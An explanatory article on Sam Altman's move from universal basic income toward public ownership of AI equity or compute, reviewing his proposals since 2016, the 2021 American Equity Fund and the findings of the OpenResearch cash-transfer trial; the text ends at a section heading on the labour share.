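# Sam Altman's shift from universal basic income to collective ownership of AI

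## What did Altman say about basic income in April 2026?

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions or income test. Sam Altman supported the idea for years, but in a podcast interview released on 29 April 2026, he said that he no longer believed in it "as much as I once did" and had become more interested in collective ownership, his phrase for giving the public a share in AI. By early June, Senator Sanders and President Trump had both embraced some kind of public stake in AI's growth, as Cappelletti and Kim reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (2026).

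Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He put $14 million of his own money into a trial of unconditional cash payments, according to the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily. His change of mind matters because he funded research into what cash does and because he runs one of the companies whose shares or computers the public might come to own. By late September 2026, OpenAI was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to a Bloomberg programme note on CEOInterviews.AI's page *Sam Altman*.

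When Altman became less enthusiastic about UBI, he moved away from a position close to the standard view in his industry. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, recalls that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told a Harvard graduation audience in 2017 that UBI was worth exploring to give everyone a cushion to try new ideas. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, gave $3 million to cash programmes in American cities.

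### Basic income, equity and compute

People use "basic income" loosely. The Basic Income Earth Network, an international association that promotes the idea, strictly defines it as a periodic cash payment to each individual, who doesn't have to prove need or look for work to get it. The definition appears on the same page as Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026).

Most trials test a narrower policy called guaranteed income, which gives regular, unconditional cash to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. The study Altman helped fund was one of these trials. The "AI Dividend" is another, although Asia Business Daily describes it as a basic income experiment. It pays $1,000 a month for one year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost jobs or income because of AI. Such trials can show how the money affects the people who get it, but not how giving it to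 a whole country would affect prices, wages and taxes.

Equity means shares in a company. Someone who holds one of a company's million equal shares owns a millionth of it. The value of that share doubles if the company's value doubles, and it can also fall to zero. Shares sometimes carry votes. A government can hold equity on behalf of its citizens through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund such as Norway's, and pay some of the returns to each person as a citizen dividend. Knight quotes an AI version from Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, in which a fund owns half of all AI shares and pays every citizen a yearly dividend. OpenAI calls its own version a public wealth fund.

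Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres and the electricity to run them. Owning compute differs from owning shares because a person could use it directly, to run an AI system on a problem of their own. They could also sell it to somebody who wanted it more.

### The interview

Altman was talking to Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic and host of Atlantic Re:think's podcast *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. They recorded the 53-minute conversation at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. In the podcast's feed, a chapter titled "Will AI make the wealth gap worse?" runs from 24:04 to 27:01.

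Altman's exact phrasing shouldn't be given too much weight, because he was answering a question in passing, not launching a policy. The same episode also covered cybersecurity, flattering chatbots and the future of publishing. It wasn't quite a newsroom interview either, because the podcast's web address is in the "sponsored" part of The Atlantic's site, and the season's trailer credits the accounting and consulting firm PwC as a collaborator.

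JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* quotes Altman as saying that he no longer believed in UBI "as much as I once did". It then quotes him as saying, "I'm much more interested in ways where we think about kind of collective ownership." Both statements are comparisons, so they don't show how much he still believes in UBI.

Altman then allowed, according to Asia Business Daily, that a fixed payment could be useful and was in some ways a good idea. But he said that such a payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", as quoted by Weeks, a newsletter writer critical of these schemes. The JBizNews headline includes more of the complaint, "for this next phase", which narrows the claim considerably. Altman can consistently think that $1,000 a month helps a poor family in Texas today and that it will be the wrong tool for an economy in which AI does much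 of the work, so evidence that cash helps people now would not refute him.

The next phase is different, in his account, because AI upsets the balance between labour and capital. Economists divide a country's income into the part that goes to workers as pay and the part that goes mostly to the owners of capital, such as shares, buildings, machines and software. If a firm replaces a bookkeeper with an AI service at a third of the price, the bookkeeper's pay disappears. Some of it becomes profit for the firm, some becomes revenue for the AI company, and some may go to customers through lower prices. If this happens across millions of jobs, the economy as a whole might be richer, but people who live on their pay and own very little would lose their claim on its income. This is a forecast, and the reported remarks include no figures for how far the shift has gone or how fast it will go.

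This led him to the idea that people need a shared upside, so that they do better when AI does better. A fixed payment doesn't provide that. If AI companies grow tenfold, the payment stays the same and the gap between its recipients and the companies' shareholders widens. Altman had made a similar point in July 2025, when he told the podcaster Theo Von that he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", as Rajan recounts, and that he used to be really excited about things like UBI. The April interview therefore drew wide attention to a shift that was at least nine months old.

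Altman objected to a "fixed" cash payment, at least in the words the press reported. A government could instead tie the payment to national income or to the profits of AI companies, so that it would grow along with AI without giving people ownership of anything. His objection doesn't apply to that kind of basic income.

Altman was vague about what people should own. Weeks quotes him as wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". These options differ substantially. Equity gives people money, and perhaps votes, and exposes them to the stock market. Compute gives them the use of a machine, which is worth a lot to someone with a business idea but not much to someone who needs to pay the rent, unless they can sell it easily. Altman seems to have been thinking aloud rather than listing worked-out options.

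Asia Business Daily links Altman's interest in handing out compute to a fear that AI could become limited and expensive, so that people who are already rich secure most of it. Altman makes this argument in more detail in Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. He expects AI companies to sell intelligence on a meter, as utilities sell electricity or water, and demand to keep climbing. If supply falls short, he says, AI will become so expensive that it "kind of goes to rich people", unless central planners ration it.

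This is his only argument against cash that does not depend on the payment being flat. If the supply of AI can't grow, giving everyone more money to spend on it mostly pushes up the price, and the rich still outbid everybody else. Guaranteeing everyone a portion of the supply would avoid that problem. But the argument supports a share of compute much better than a share of OpenAI's stock, which would only give people more money to bid with. It is also an argument for building more data centres, which OpenAI needs anyway and which presumably interested his audience at an infrastructure summit.

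### How the press retold it

Altman said he no longer believes in universal basic income "as much as I once did". Ending the quotation at "income" would make a stronger headline, but it would turn a qualified statement into a flat rejection. The JBizNews title avoided this by keeping the word "useful", and that version also ran at Yahoo Finance on 8 May, as *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* (2026). Asia Business Daily told its readers outright that he had not completely rejected basic income. Weeks described him as "walking back his most famous policy idea", which is fair if it means a partial retreat.

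Other retellings were milder. According to the Yahoo Finance text, Altman thinks UBI "alone" won't be enough. Knight, writing for the Basic Income Earth Network in July, also uses "alone", in italics. The word suggests that Altman wants both cash and ownership. He may well want both, but he doesn't say so in the quoted remarks, and "much more interested in" sounds more like a change of priority than an addition. Knight also misdates the interview to May and says Altman advocated "universal basic compute" or public wealth funds. Altman had floated the first idea earlier, and the second comes from a policy paper that OpenAI published in April. Neither appears in the sentences that the press quoted from the interview.

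### What he left open

Altman's reported remarks don't specify how large the public's share would be. The size matters because a fund that owned 1% of the AI companies would be little more than a gesture compared with one that owned 50%. The only limit on record is secondhand and comes from early June, when Altman met Sanders, who had just proposed that the public take 50%. People with knowledge of the conversation told Cappelletti and Kim that Altman wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support that threshold. He didn't say that in public, and the account doesn't give a figure he would accept.

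Altman also did not explain who would pay. Companies could donate shares, a government could buy them with tax money, or a law could require firms to issue new ones, which would dilute existing shareholders' stakes. Each option puts the cost on different people. In the quoted remarks, he also did not say whether "collective" means Americans or everyone, or whether people could sell their portion. If they could, someone short of money might sell in the first year and then have neither the shares nor a basic income.

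A citizen can receive a dividend every year without having any influence over what the company does. Weeks fears that private schemes of this sort will replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and argues that real redistribution requires public legislation and progressive taxes. Altman has said that control worries him. In August, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026), he told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". But he was speaking about the direction of AI in general, and his April remarks don't connect ownership to a vote.

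## What had Altman proposed before?

In 2021, Altman proposed a plan that specified tax rates and a dollar figure for each adult, answering several of the questions he left open in April 2026. His interest in basic income had led him to that plan.

### Basic income, 2016 to 2019

In January 2016 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in early-stage start-ups. In *Basic Income* (2016) he announced that it wanted to fund a study of giving people enough money to live on, without conditions, and he advertised for a researcher to spend five years on it. He expected technology to keep eliminating traditional jobs while creating massive new wealth, and he was "fairly confident" that some version of the policy would eventually exist on a national scale. He also thought it "impossible to truly have equality of opportunity without some version of guaranteed income". This is a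 strong endorsement of cash, because it treats a regular income as necessary for fairness regardless of what else people own.

He was less sure how people would behave. He wanted the study to find out whether they would sit around and play video games or create new things, and whether they would produce more value than they received. More than a year later, he still acknowledged that people might stop working, according to Business Insider's *One of the biggest VCs in Silicon Valley*.

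In May 2016, Altman and two colleagues, Elizabeth Rhodes and Matt Krisiloff, announced a basic income pilot in Oakland, California, in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016). They described basic income as a floor above which people could earn as much as they wanted, and admitted that they had no plan for funding it. They hoped the technology that made a basic income necessary would also make it affordable, by creating abundance and cutting the cost of living. In a tweet that appears in Freelancers Union's *Y Combinator launches basic income project in Oakland, CA* (2016), Altman called for something like basic income as a cushion while people moved to "the jobs of the future".

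By November 2017 Altman was describing the payment as a kind of ownership. In *American Equity*, which Quartz covered at the time, he proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what the country produces in a year). He compared this to "owning something like a share in America" and hoped it would give citizens a common interest in the country's success, as shareholders have in their company's. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars a year and rise to between 10% and 20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled. GDP per person was then about $60,000, so 10% of the doubled figure would be about $12,000 per person, and more per adult because children would not receive payments.

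The plan would have paid every adult in cash, not company stock, regardless of need. A writer for the technology site HackerNoon later read it as a case for UBI, although Altman never used the term in the essay. The payment would have grown with the economy, so Altman had already proposed a basic income to which his 2026 complaint about fixed payments does not apply.

Altman was still enthusiastic about UBI in January 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019). Cowen suggested that voters who resent immigrants getting free money might let fewer of them in under a UBI. Altman found this the most sympathetic argument against the policy, and he wanted more immigration, but he thought its benefits were so large that he would "take the trade". He called UBI "so obviously the right thing to do" on grounds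 of social justice.

He didn't expect governments to adopt it soon, though. In the same conversation he imagined bypassing them with a cryptocurrency that gave a coin to every person on Earth, so that redistribution could happen outside any state's control. World, the identity and cryptocurrency project that he co-founded, resembles this. It hands out its own tokens, and scans people's irises to check that each account belongs to a different person, so that nobody can collect twice. When the project launched in 2023, under the name Worldcoin, its founders presented it as a potential path to a UBI funded by AI. But it lacked that funding. The tokens are worth only what buyers will pay for them, and giving them to everybody doesn't move any of an AI company's income to the public.

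### The American Equity Fund

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman, by then running OpenAI, proposed giving people company shares. The title refers to the observation that, for decades, computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. He expected AI to lower the price of most goods in a similar way, because labour accounts for so much of their cost. But cheap labour also means low pay, and he thought power would shift from workers to owners. He expected income taxes to work badly in such an economy, so he wanted to tax companies and land, which he believed would hold most of its value.

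Each year, every company above a valuation that Altman did not specify would give the American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5% of its market value. The company could issue new shares, which would take no cash but would dilute existing shareholders. Private landowners would pay the fund 2.5% of their land's value each year, in dollars. The fund would then pay every citizen over 18 each year, partly in dollars and partly in shares, to use as they liked. Altman's arithmetic implies that the fund would pass on everything it collected each year.

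He preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore, and because anyone who owns Amazon stock wants Amazon to do well. The idea for the land tax came from Henry George, a nineteenth-century American political economist. Altman reasoned that a plot becomes more valuable because of the employers, shops and public transport around it, so it is fair for the owner to share that value with the society that created it.

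To estimate the payment, Altman (2021) valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land, excluding buildings, at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double within a decade, then took off 15% because a new tax on an asset makes it worth less to its owner. For 250 million adults, he got about $13,500 a year each, though his figures give $13,600.

| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
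| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Doubled over ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

If the fund passed on the shares without selling them, only $5,100 of the $13,500 would be cash. A couple whose house stands on land worth $400,000 would owe $10,000 in land tax and receive $10,200 in cash, leaving them with a net $200 plus about $17,000 in stock. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, a 2021 news item, called the whole $13,500 a basic income in its headline, but that term fits the cash from the land tax much better than the shares.

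The $13,500 estimate is shaky. Half of it depends on the assumed doubling in values, without which the same tax would have yielded $6,800 per adult in 2021. Altman also counted all $50 trillion of company value, although his tax would spare smaller firms. To soften the shock, he wanted the full 2.5% rates to apply only once GDP had grown by 50% from the day the law passed, and he noted that the most recent 50% had taken 13 years. At that pace, the rates would still be too low in year ten to produce $13,500. On this schedule, the estimate depends on AI speeding up growth, although Altman presented it as one that didn't.

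Under the 2021 plan's annual 2.5% tax, investors who neither bought nor sold shares would see their portion of a company shrink by more than a fifth in ten years and by half in about 28. If citizens kept all the shares they received, they would own the other half. The plan could therefore have gradually given the public the 50% stake that Altman reportedly told Sanders in 2026 he couldn't support. It also covered all large companies, while Sanders was asking only for stakes in AI companies.

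Altman considered how people might get around the scheme. The government would bar citizens from selling their future payments or borrowing against them. A constitutional amendment would limit the tax rates, to stop voters from repeatedly raising their own payments. Companies that moved abroad would still owe the tax if they earned enough of their revenue in America. Large private companies could defer the tax for a few years until they listed on the stock market. Cash that has left a company no longer counts towards its taxable value, so he was more worried that companies would pay out money to shareholders when they should be investing it, and he offered no remedy for this.

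### From shares to compute, 2022 to 2025

In early 2022 Altman defended the plan at a seminar held by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation (*Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, 2022). When the host asked what policies would make growth inclusive, he replied, "Make everybody an owner." He also told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously, but warned that his economic and policy ones were "probably bad".

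When asked why the government should hand out shares instead of taxing wealth and paying out the proceeds as income, Altman gave a psychological reason. He said that people given $3,000 would resent Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, for getting richer if the company then rose by 25%, but people given an Amazon share would be delighted because they had gained too. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, loved the idea of making everybody an owner but thought the choice between shares and cash wouldn't matter much in the short term. He also expected rich people to escape the tax by moving money into gold, art and yachts. Altman wasn't worried about yachts, because they don't go up in value and so can't produce runaway wealth.

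At the same seminar, the economist Daniel Susskind asked how people without work would feel that they were contributing to society. Altman answered that UBI was "only half the solution". He thought the missing half was meaning or fulfilment, although the phrase sounds like an early version of his 2026 position.

Altman also remained interested in taxing land. During his 2023 world tour, while meeting heads of state about AI regulation, he quietly promoted Henry George's ideas, according to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*. In May 2024, he suggested giving people shares of computing power, an idea he called universal basic compute. "You own like part of the productivity," he said on the All-In podcast, as quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. TechSpot reported that he still believed in the benefits of UBI but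 thought compute could supplant it.

By February 2025 he was considering whether the public needed to own anything. In *Three Observations*, a blog essay covered by SiliconANGLE (2025), he wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. He was open to giving everyone on Earth a compute budget, but he could also see many ways in which making AI as cheap as possible would be enough, without a fund, a tax or a new kind of property.

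By July, when he talked to Theo Von, Altman was proposing ownership again. TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman on Theo Von* (2025) summarises his proposal as "universal basic wealth", meaning stakes in what AI produces that would compound over time. It also reports him arguing that people's satisfaction depends more on how fast their wealth is growing than on how much they have, a point he seems not to have made in the earlier essays. If that is right, even a generous flat payment would disappoint people.

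### How much changed in 2026

James O'Donnell, writing in July 2026 in The Algorithm, MIT Technology Review's AI newsletter, called Altman's plan for a public stake in OpenAI "old news" in some ways, and the 2021 version "more radical". The record mostly supports this. Altman was talking about ownership in 2017 and had designed a fund around company shares by 2021. In 2022 he doubted that a capitalist society could last if most people didn't "own part of the upside". His remark to The Atlantic that "everybody's got to participate in the upside", as quoted by JBizNews, nearly repeats this. He had also never thought cash was enough, and warned in both 2017 and 2021 that redistribution would disappoint while housing, healthcare and education stayed so expensive.

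The shift looks bigger when measured from 2016, when Altman believed that equality of opportunity was impossible without a guaranteed income. Ten years later he said he believed in basic income less than he once had, so he had probably changed his mind about something. In 2019 he was willing to accept less immigration in exchange for a UBI. He proposed it so often as an answer to mass unemployment that the Bloomberg reporter Ellen Huet built part of a podcast episode around it.

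The evidence fits a change of emphasis on ownership and a real loss of enthusiasm for cash. Altman's older proposals promised people a floor that would keep them out of poverty and a share of the upside if the economy boomed. The 2021 fund was supposed to provide both. In the 2026 remarks that the press quoted, he kept the upside but mentioned the floor only as a concession. The 2021 plan would also have taxed every large company and every private landowner in the country, but in the 2026 remarks he named nobody who would pay. That omission seems more important than the change in the headlines, although a podcast answer will always be less detailed than an essay that more than thirty people read in draft.

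Altman's enthusiasm probably faded between May 2024, when according to TechSpot he still saw benefits in UBI, and July 2025, when he spoke of it in the past tense. The first results of the cash study he had helped fund came out in July 2024.

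## What did the cash study he helped to fund find?

Between November 2020 and October 2023, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month with no conditions. They spent more and worked a little less than they would have without the money, and for about a year they felt better. The trial grew out of the study Altman had announced in 2016. OpenResearch, a nonprofit he launched, led the research, and Elizabeth Rhodes, who had announced the Oakland pilot with him, co-wrote its main papers.

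### How the trial worked

Participants were between 21 and 40, with household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty level. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the payment equalled about 40% of their average household income in 2019, which was about $29,900. They lived in and around Dallas and Chicago, or in smaller towns and rural counties in the same regions. The two local nonprofits that made the payments left out people who received federal disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because they could have lost that support by receiving the extra cash.

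Most participants joined after getting a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the nonprofits sent about 1.1 million of these letters and fewer than 39,000 people answered. The letters didn't mention $1,000, so that people who missed out wouldn't be upset or stop answering surveys. Once 3,000 people had enrolled, a third were randomly chosen to get $1,000 a month, and the rest got $50. Because the choice was random, the two groups started out alike, and the researchers can attribute later differences to the extra $950 a month.

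Response rates were unusually high, with about 97% of participants answering the main survey halfway through and 96% answering the one near the end. The researchers also collected time diaries from a phone app, credit records, blood samples from about 1,200 people, and the pay reports employers must send to state unemployment agencies.

Press accounts give different figures for the funding. In one, Altman gave $14 million of the $60 million raised. In another, $24 million of the transfers came through OpenResearch. Both could be right, since OpenResearch could have passed on other people's money as well as his. The research papers don't settle this. Their acknowledgments mention private donors without names or amounts, along with grants from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The payments must have cost about $39.6 million, with $36 million going to the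 group that received larger payments and $3.6 million to the other. If Altman gave $14 million, that would cover a little over a third of them.

### Work and pay

People who received $1,000 a month were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than people who received $50. Vivalt and colleagues prefer this estimate in their September 2025 revision. It is almost double the first estimate, from September 2024, when University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024) put the drop at two points.

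The early results came mostly from surveys. The later ones add employers' reports to the state, which show a much bigger drop. Those reports leave out gig work and most self-employment, which recipients might have moved into, but recipients didn't report doing more of this work. The table gives the main estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment | 95% range |
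|---|---|---|
| Employed, surveys only | −2.2 points | −4.6 to +0.2 |
| Employed, employers' reports only | −6.6 points | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Employed, both combined | −3.9 points | −7.2 to −0.6 |
| Hours worked per week | −1.4 | −2.6 to −0.2 |
| Hours per week, with partner's | −2.4 | −4.0 to −0.8 |
| Own wages per year, combined data | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |

The researchers added small declines in other income to the drop in wages and estimated a total loss of about $1,800 a year per person, or roughly 5%. An intermediate version of the paper put the loss at about $2,000. The range for wages just includes zero, so the $1,800 figure is less certain than it looks. Answers to a separate survey question about total personal income showed a clearer fall of $2,300.

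Partners cut their hours too. Households earned about 29 cents less for each extra dollar they received, which left them 71 cents better off, or about $8,100 a year. Most of the change came from people having no main job, rather than from shorter hours or dropping a second job. The gap between the groups widened as the trial went on, then seemed to narrow near the end, when recipients were looking for work more actively. After the payments stopped, it was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

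Recipients mainly used the extra time for leisure, one of the possibilities Altman had raised in 2016. They didn't spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills. They were more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but the increase in businesses actually started was close to zero, and the data rule out anything above 2.6 percentage points. The new ventures were small; one person, for example, bought a vending machine for an apartment block.

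The money didn't lead to better jobs either. Advocates had hoped it would let people hold out for work that suited them, and recipients did stay out of work a little longer, adding 0.8 months to an average spell of 7.8 months. They were more likely to have applied for a job recently, though they seem to have sent fewer applications. But their jobs were no better paid or more secure, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average wage rise of more than 60 cents an hour. They found no significant effect on education overall. People in their twenties may have studied more, which could partly explain why they cut back most on work, but the researchers call this subgroup comparison exploratory.

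Recipients came to value work slightly more, even as they worked less. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on attitudes reports a 2% rise in an index of how important people think work is, and more support for work requirements in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One recipient, Kenzie, was painting murals and customising tennis shoes when she enrolled. She used some of the money to train for an insurance licence and had a formal job by the end. She credited both the programme and her own effort, and doubted that her ex-husband would have done anything good with the cash.

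OpenResearch concludes that people worked less because the money let them make choices that suited their families, not because they cared less about work. The interviews support this for some people, but given the time diaries, it is safer to say that people on average took more leisure. Vivalt and colleagues also suggest that people who have come to think worse of not working may be less willing to admit to it in a survey, which would help explain why employers' reports showed a larger drop than the surveys did.

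### Spending, saving and moving home

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients' households spent at least $310 more a month, with over half of the increase going on food, rent and transport. Together, gifts and loans to family and donations to charity had the largest percentage increase, 25%, but this was only $22 a month.

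Those figures leave much of the money unaccounted for. In the researchers' 2024 breakdown, 33 cents of each extra dollar went on measured spending and 22 cents replaced lost earnings, while net savings didn't rise, so 47 cents was missing. They think most of this was spending that people forgot to report, as happens in most household surveys. After adjusting for the underreporting, they first estimated that people spent 65 to 81 cents of each dollar. The ranges in the current abstract add up to 56 to 74 cents.

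Recipients were paid $34,200 more than the control group over the three years, but very little of that became wealth. They built up between $1,000 and $2,300 more in savings, but they also borrowed more, partly for cars. Their net worth, meaning what they owned minus what they owed, was about $1,000 lower than the control group's. That estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could easily be zero, but an increase of more than $5,700 is unlikely. This matters for the argument about ownership because it suggests that people this short of money won't turn a monthly payment into assets on their own, at least when they know it's temporary.

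About 43% of the control group moved home during the study, and the share was about four percentage points higher among recipients. Most people who moved went to a different neighbourhood within the same area. Recipients were also more likely to pay for their own housing instead of living with family or friends, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs.

### Stress, food and health

The clearest benefits came in the first year, when recipients were much less stressed than the control group and had less trouble affording food. By the second year their mental health was no better than the control group's, and by the end they were no better able to meet their food needs. Life satisfaction was also higher in the first year, but the difference then shrank. By the end recipients were slightly less satisfied than the control group, although that gap was small enough to be due to chance.

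There are several possible reasons. People may get used to having more money. The first year also fell during the pandemic, when extra money might have helped more than usual, and in the last year recipients knew that the payments were about to stop. The trial can't separate these explanations. The first would support Altman's 2025 remark that people care more about how fast their wealth is growing than about how much they have. But nobody in the trial received growing payments, so it provides no evidence that such payments would have kept people happier.

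Physical health didn't improve at any point. Miller and colleagues combined several measures into an index and could rule out a gain of more than 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar didn't improve. Recipients used more hospital and emergency care, and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. The participants were about 30 on average, and three years is a short time for money to affect their cardiovascular health, so this is weak evidence about what a lifelong income would do. The trial was also far too small to measure an effect on deaths, and its results are consistent with both no change in mortality and a 79% reduction.

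Recipients were 4.3 percentage points more likely to report a disability, perhaps because they saw doctors more often and got a diagnosis. By the end of the study this difference was no longer significant.

A paper on parenting and children followed in July 2025. According to Vivalt and colleagues' summary, the money had limited effects on families. Parents spent more on their children, but the children's education did not improve substantially. Parents also reported more developmental difficulties and stress in their children, possibly because they were watching the children more closely. The money did not affect participants' political preferences or whether they took part in politics.

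### Failure or modest success?

When the first papers came out in July 2024, Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* (2024) called the results of this study and another one mixed and unlikely to change anybody's mind. That was a fair prediction, because people disagree about what the money is supposed to do.

Some supporters had treated cash as an investment that would pay for itself through better jobs, new businesses and healthier lives. By that standard, the trial mostly failed. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing*, an essay on basic income as health policy, notes that earlier enthusiasm rested on the idea that easing financial pressure would reduce stress and so improve health. Recent experiments, including this one, "have complicated that picture considerably". Miller and colleagues advise organisations that want to reduce health inequality to spend on things like health insurance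 and cheaper prescriptions instead. Altman had asked in 2016 whether recipients would create more economic value than they received. In market income, at least, they didn't, since their households earned less.

The same figures look much better if the aim is to make poor people less poor. Recipients' households had thousands of dollars more to live on each year, and they spent much of the increase on basics. University of Chicago Urban Labs called the drop in earnings small relative to the support. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study Executive Summary* (2024) emphasises that people had more say over their lives, but concedes that $1,000 a month "could only do so much" about chronic illness or the price of housing.

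The drop in work can also support either side's argument. It reduces the tax revenue a government needs, but for a parent who stops working a bad shift, it may be the best thing the money bought. Vivalt and colleagues end by arguing that recipients' choices showed how highly they value time away from work. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much taxpayers should be willing to pay for that time.

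Economists who specialise in the field weren't surprised by the effect on work. The researchers asked affiliates of the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict the results before they came out, and the 43 who answered the employment questions were fairly close on average, though they slightly underestimated the drop. Experts were too optimistic about wages, education and health. So the trial should probably lower people's expectations of cash as an investment more than it raises their fears about work.

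### Other American trials

Reviews of other pilots report better results for employment. Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counted at least 122 guaranteed income pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) they found 30 randomised trials with published employment results, in which the payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 gave cash to at least 500 people, and small trials produce erratic estimates. OpenResearch's trial was one of the largest, and it also paid more per month, or for longer, than most.

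The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, goes further in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo covering more than 40 pilots. It concludes that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment" and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes. That share is hard to interpret because the memo mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and recipients' own accounts. In the OpenResearch trial, employment rose over the three years among people who got $1,000 a month, but it rose more among people who got $50. Anyone who had followed only the first group might have credited the cash for the rise.

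In Compton, California, 695 low-income households received payments averaging about $500 a month for two years from 2021, and 1,402 others served as a comparison group. Balakrishnan and colleagues report in *Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (2025) that recipients' monthly income, excluding the payments, was $333 lower than the comparison group's. Recipients also spent $302 less a month, excluding major purchases such as appliances, whereas spending rose in Texas and Illinois. There are signs that Compton households were paying off debts and buying durable goods instead.

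An income drop that large is hard to explain when the amount people worked didn't change overall. An earlier version of the paper, *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*, found no effect on people who had been working full time, but a 13-point drop in labour market participation among those who had been working part time. The researchers surveyed only 1,074 people from the 2,097 households, so the Compton figures deserve less confidence than OpenResearch's. Still, the contrast suggests that another city or state might not get the same results as Dallas and Chicago.

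### What the trial can't show about UBI

The trial paid 1,000 people scattered across 19 counties, too few to affect local rents or wages as a universal payment might. If every tenant in Dallas had an extra $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents, and if millions of people worked slightly less, employers might have to raise pay. Nobody's taxes rose to fund the trial either. Vivalt and colleagues say that estimating such effects would require further research. Alaska's yearly dividend is closer to universal, but at $1,606 in 2019 it was worth less than two of the trial's monthly payments.

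The participants were also young and poor. Those with higher starting incomes seemed to cut back on work more, and a UBI would go to many people far better off than anyone in the study. It would also go to older workers, some of whom might use it to retire early. Older people and people with disabilities might gain more from a UBI than a healthy 30-year-old would, but the trial provides little evidence about them.

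Payments that end after three years are a poor guide to payments for life. Few people would give up a career for an income with a known end date, so a permanent UBI could reduce work by more. But people used nearly all of the money as it arrived, whereas the standard model of saving predicts that a typical 30-year-old would spread it over a lifetime and use only about 10% during the three years. The trial may therefore have come closer to the effects of a permanent income than the theory would suggest. Knowing that payments will continue could still change decisions about children, training or where to live, and it might prevent the loss of security that some people seem to have felt near the end of the trial.

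The pandemic is less of a problem for the employment results than for the health results. The researchers gave most weight to data from 2022 and 2023, after vaccines were widely available. But the improvements in stress and food security came almost entirely between November 2020 and October 2021, so it is unclear whether they would appear in an ordinary year.

The trial also took place in an economy where people who wanted a job could often find one. Recipients got the payment on top of their wages, and those who stopped working could expect to find work again. In the future that worries Altman, the payment might have to replace wages permanently. A small reduction in work would matter much less then, because there would be less work to do, but $1,000 a month would be a very low income for someone with nothing else. The small AI Dividend pilot comes closer to those conditions.

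The trial gave no group shares or computing power, so its disappointing results can't show that either would have worked better than cash. Shares might well have led to the same problems if recipients had sold them to pay for food and rent.

Altman didn't mention these results in the remarks that the press quoted from his April 2026 interview, though the timing would fit if they had helped change his mind. Reporters made the connection, most visibly in the headline that mentioned both his $14 million and his loss of faith in basic income. His own argument was about labour and capital, and a trial that gave people cash between 2020 and 2023 couldn't have tested it.

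## Is income moving from workers to owners?

In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received the smallest share of business output since official records began in 1947. This supports part of Altman's premise that income is moving from labour to capital. There is much less evidence that AI is the reason. The share had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT came out, and economists have so far found only limited signs of AI replacing workers.

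Altman made the argument at BlackRock's infrastructure summit in March 2026, seven weeks before The Atlantic released his interview. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital. He said this would change if "it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs most AI models. His claim was conditional, although the headline states it as fact. He also admitted, "I don't think anyone knows what to do."

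Altman was sceptical of some evidence that might have helped his case, saying that almost every company that lays people off blames AI "whether or not it really is about AI". He also described start-ups that spend money on compute instead of staff, including some in India whose founders were trying to build companies with no employees. This is the shift he has in mind, but a few start-ups can't show how common it is.

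### How economists measure the labour share
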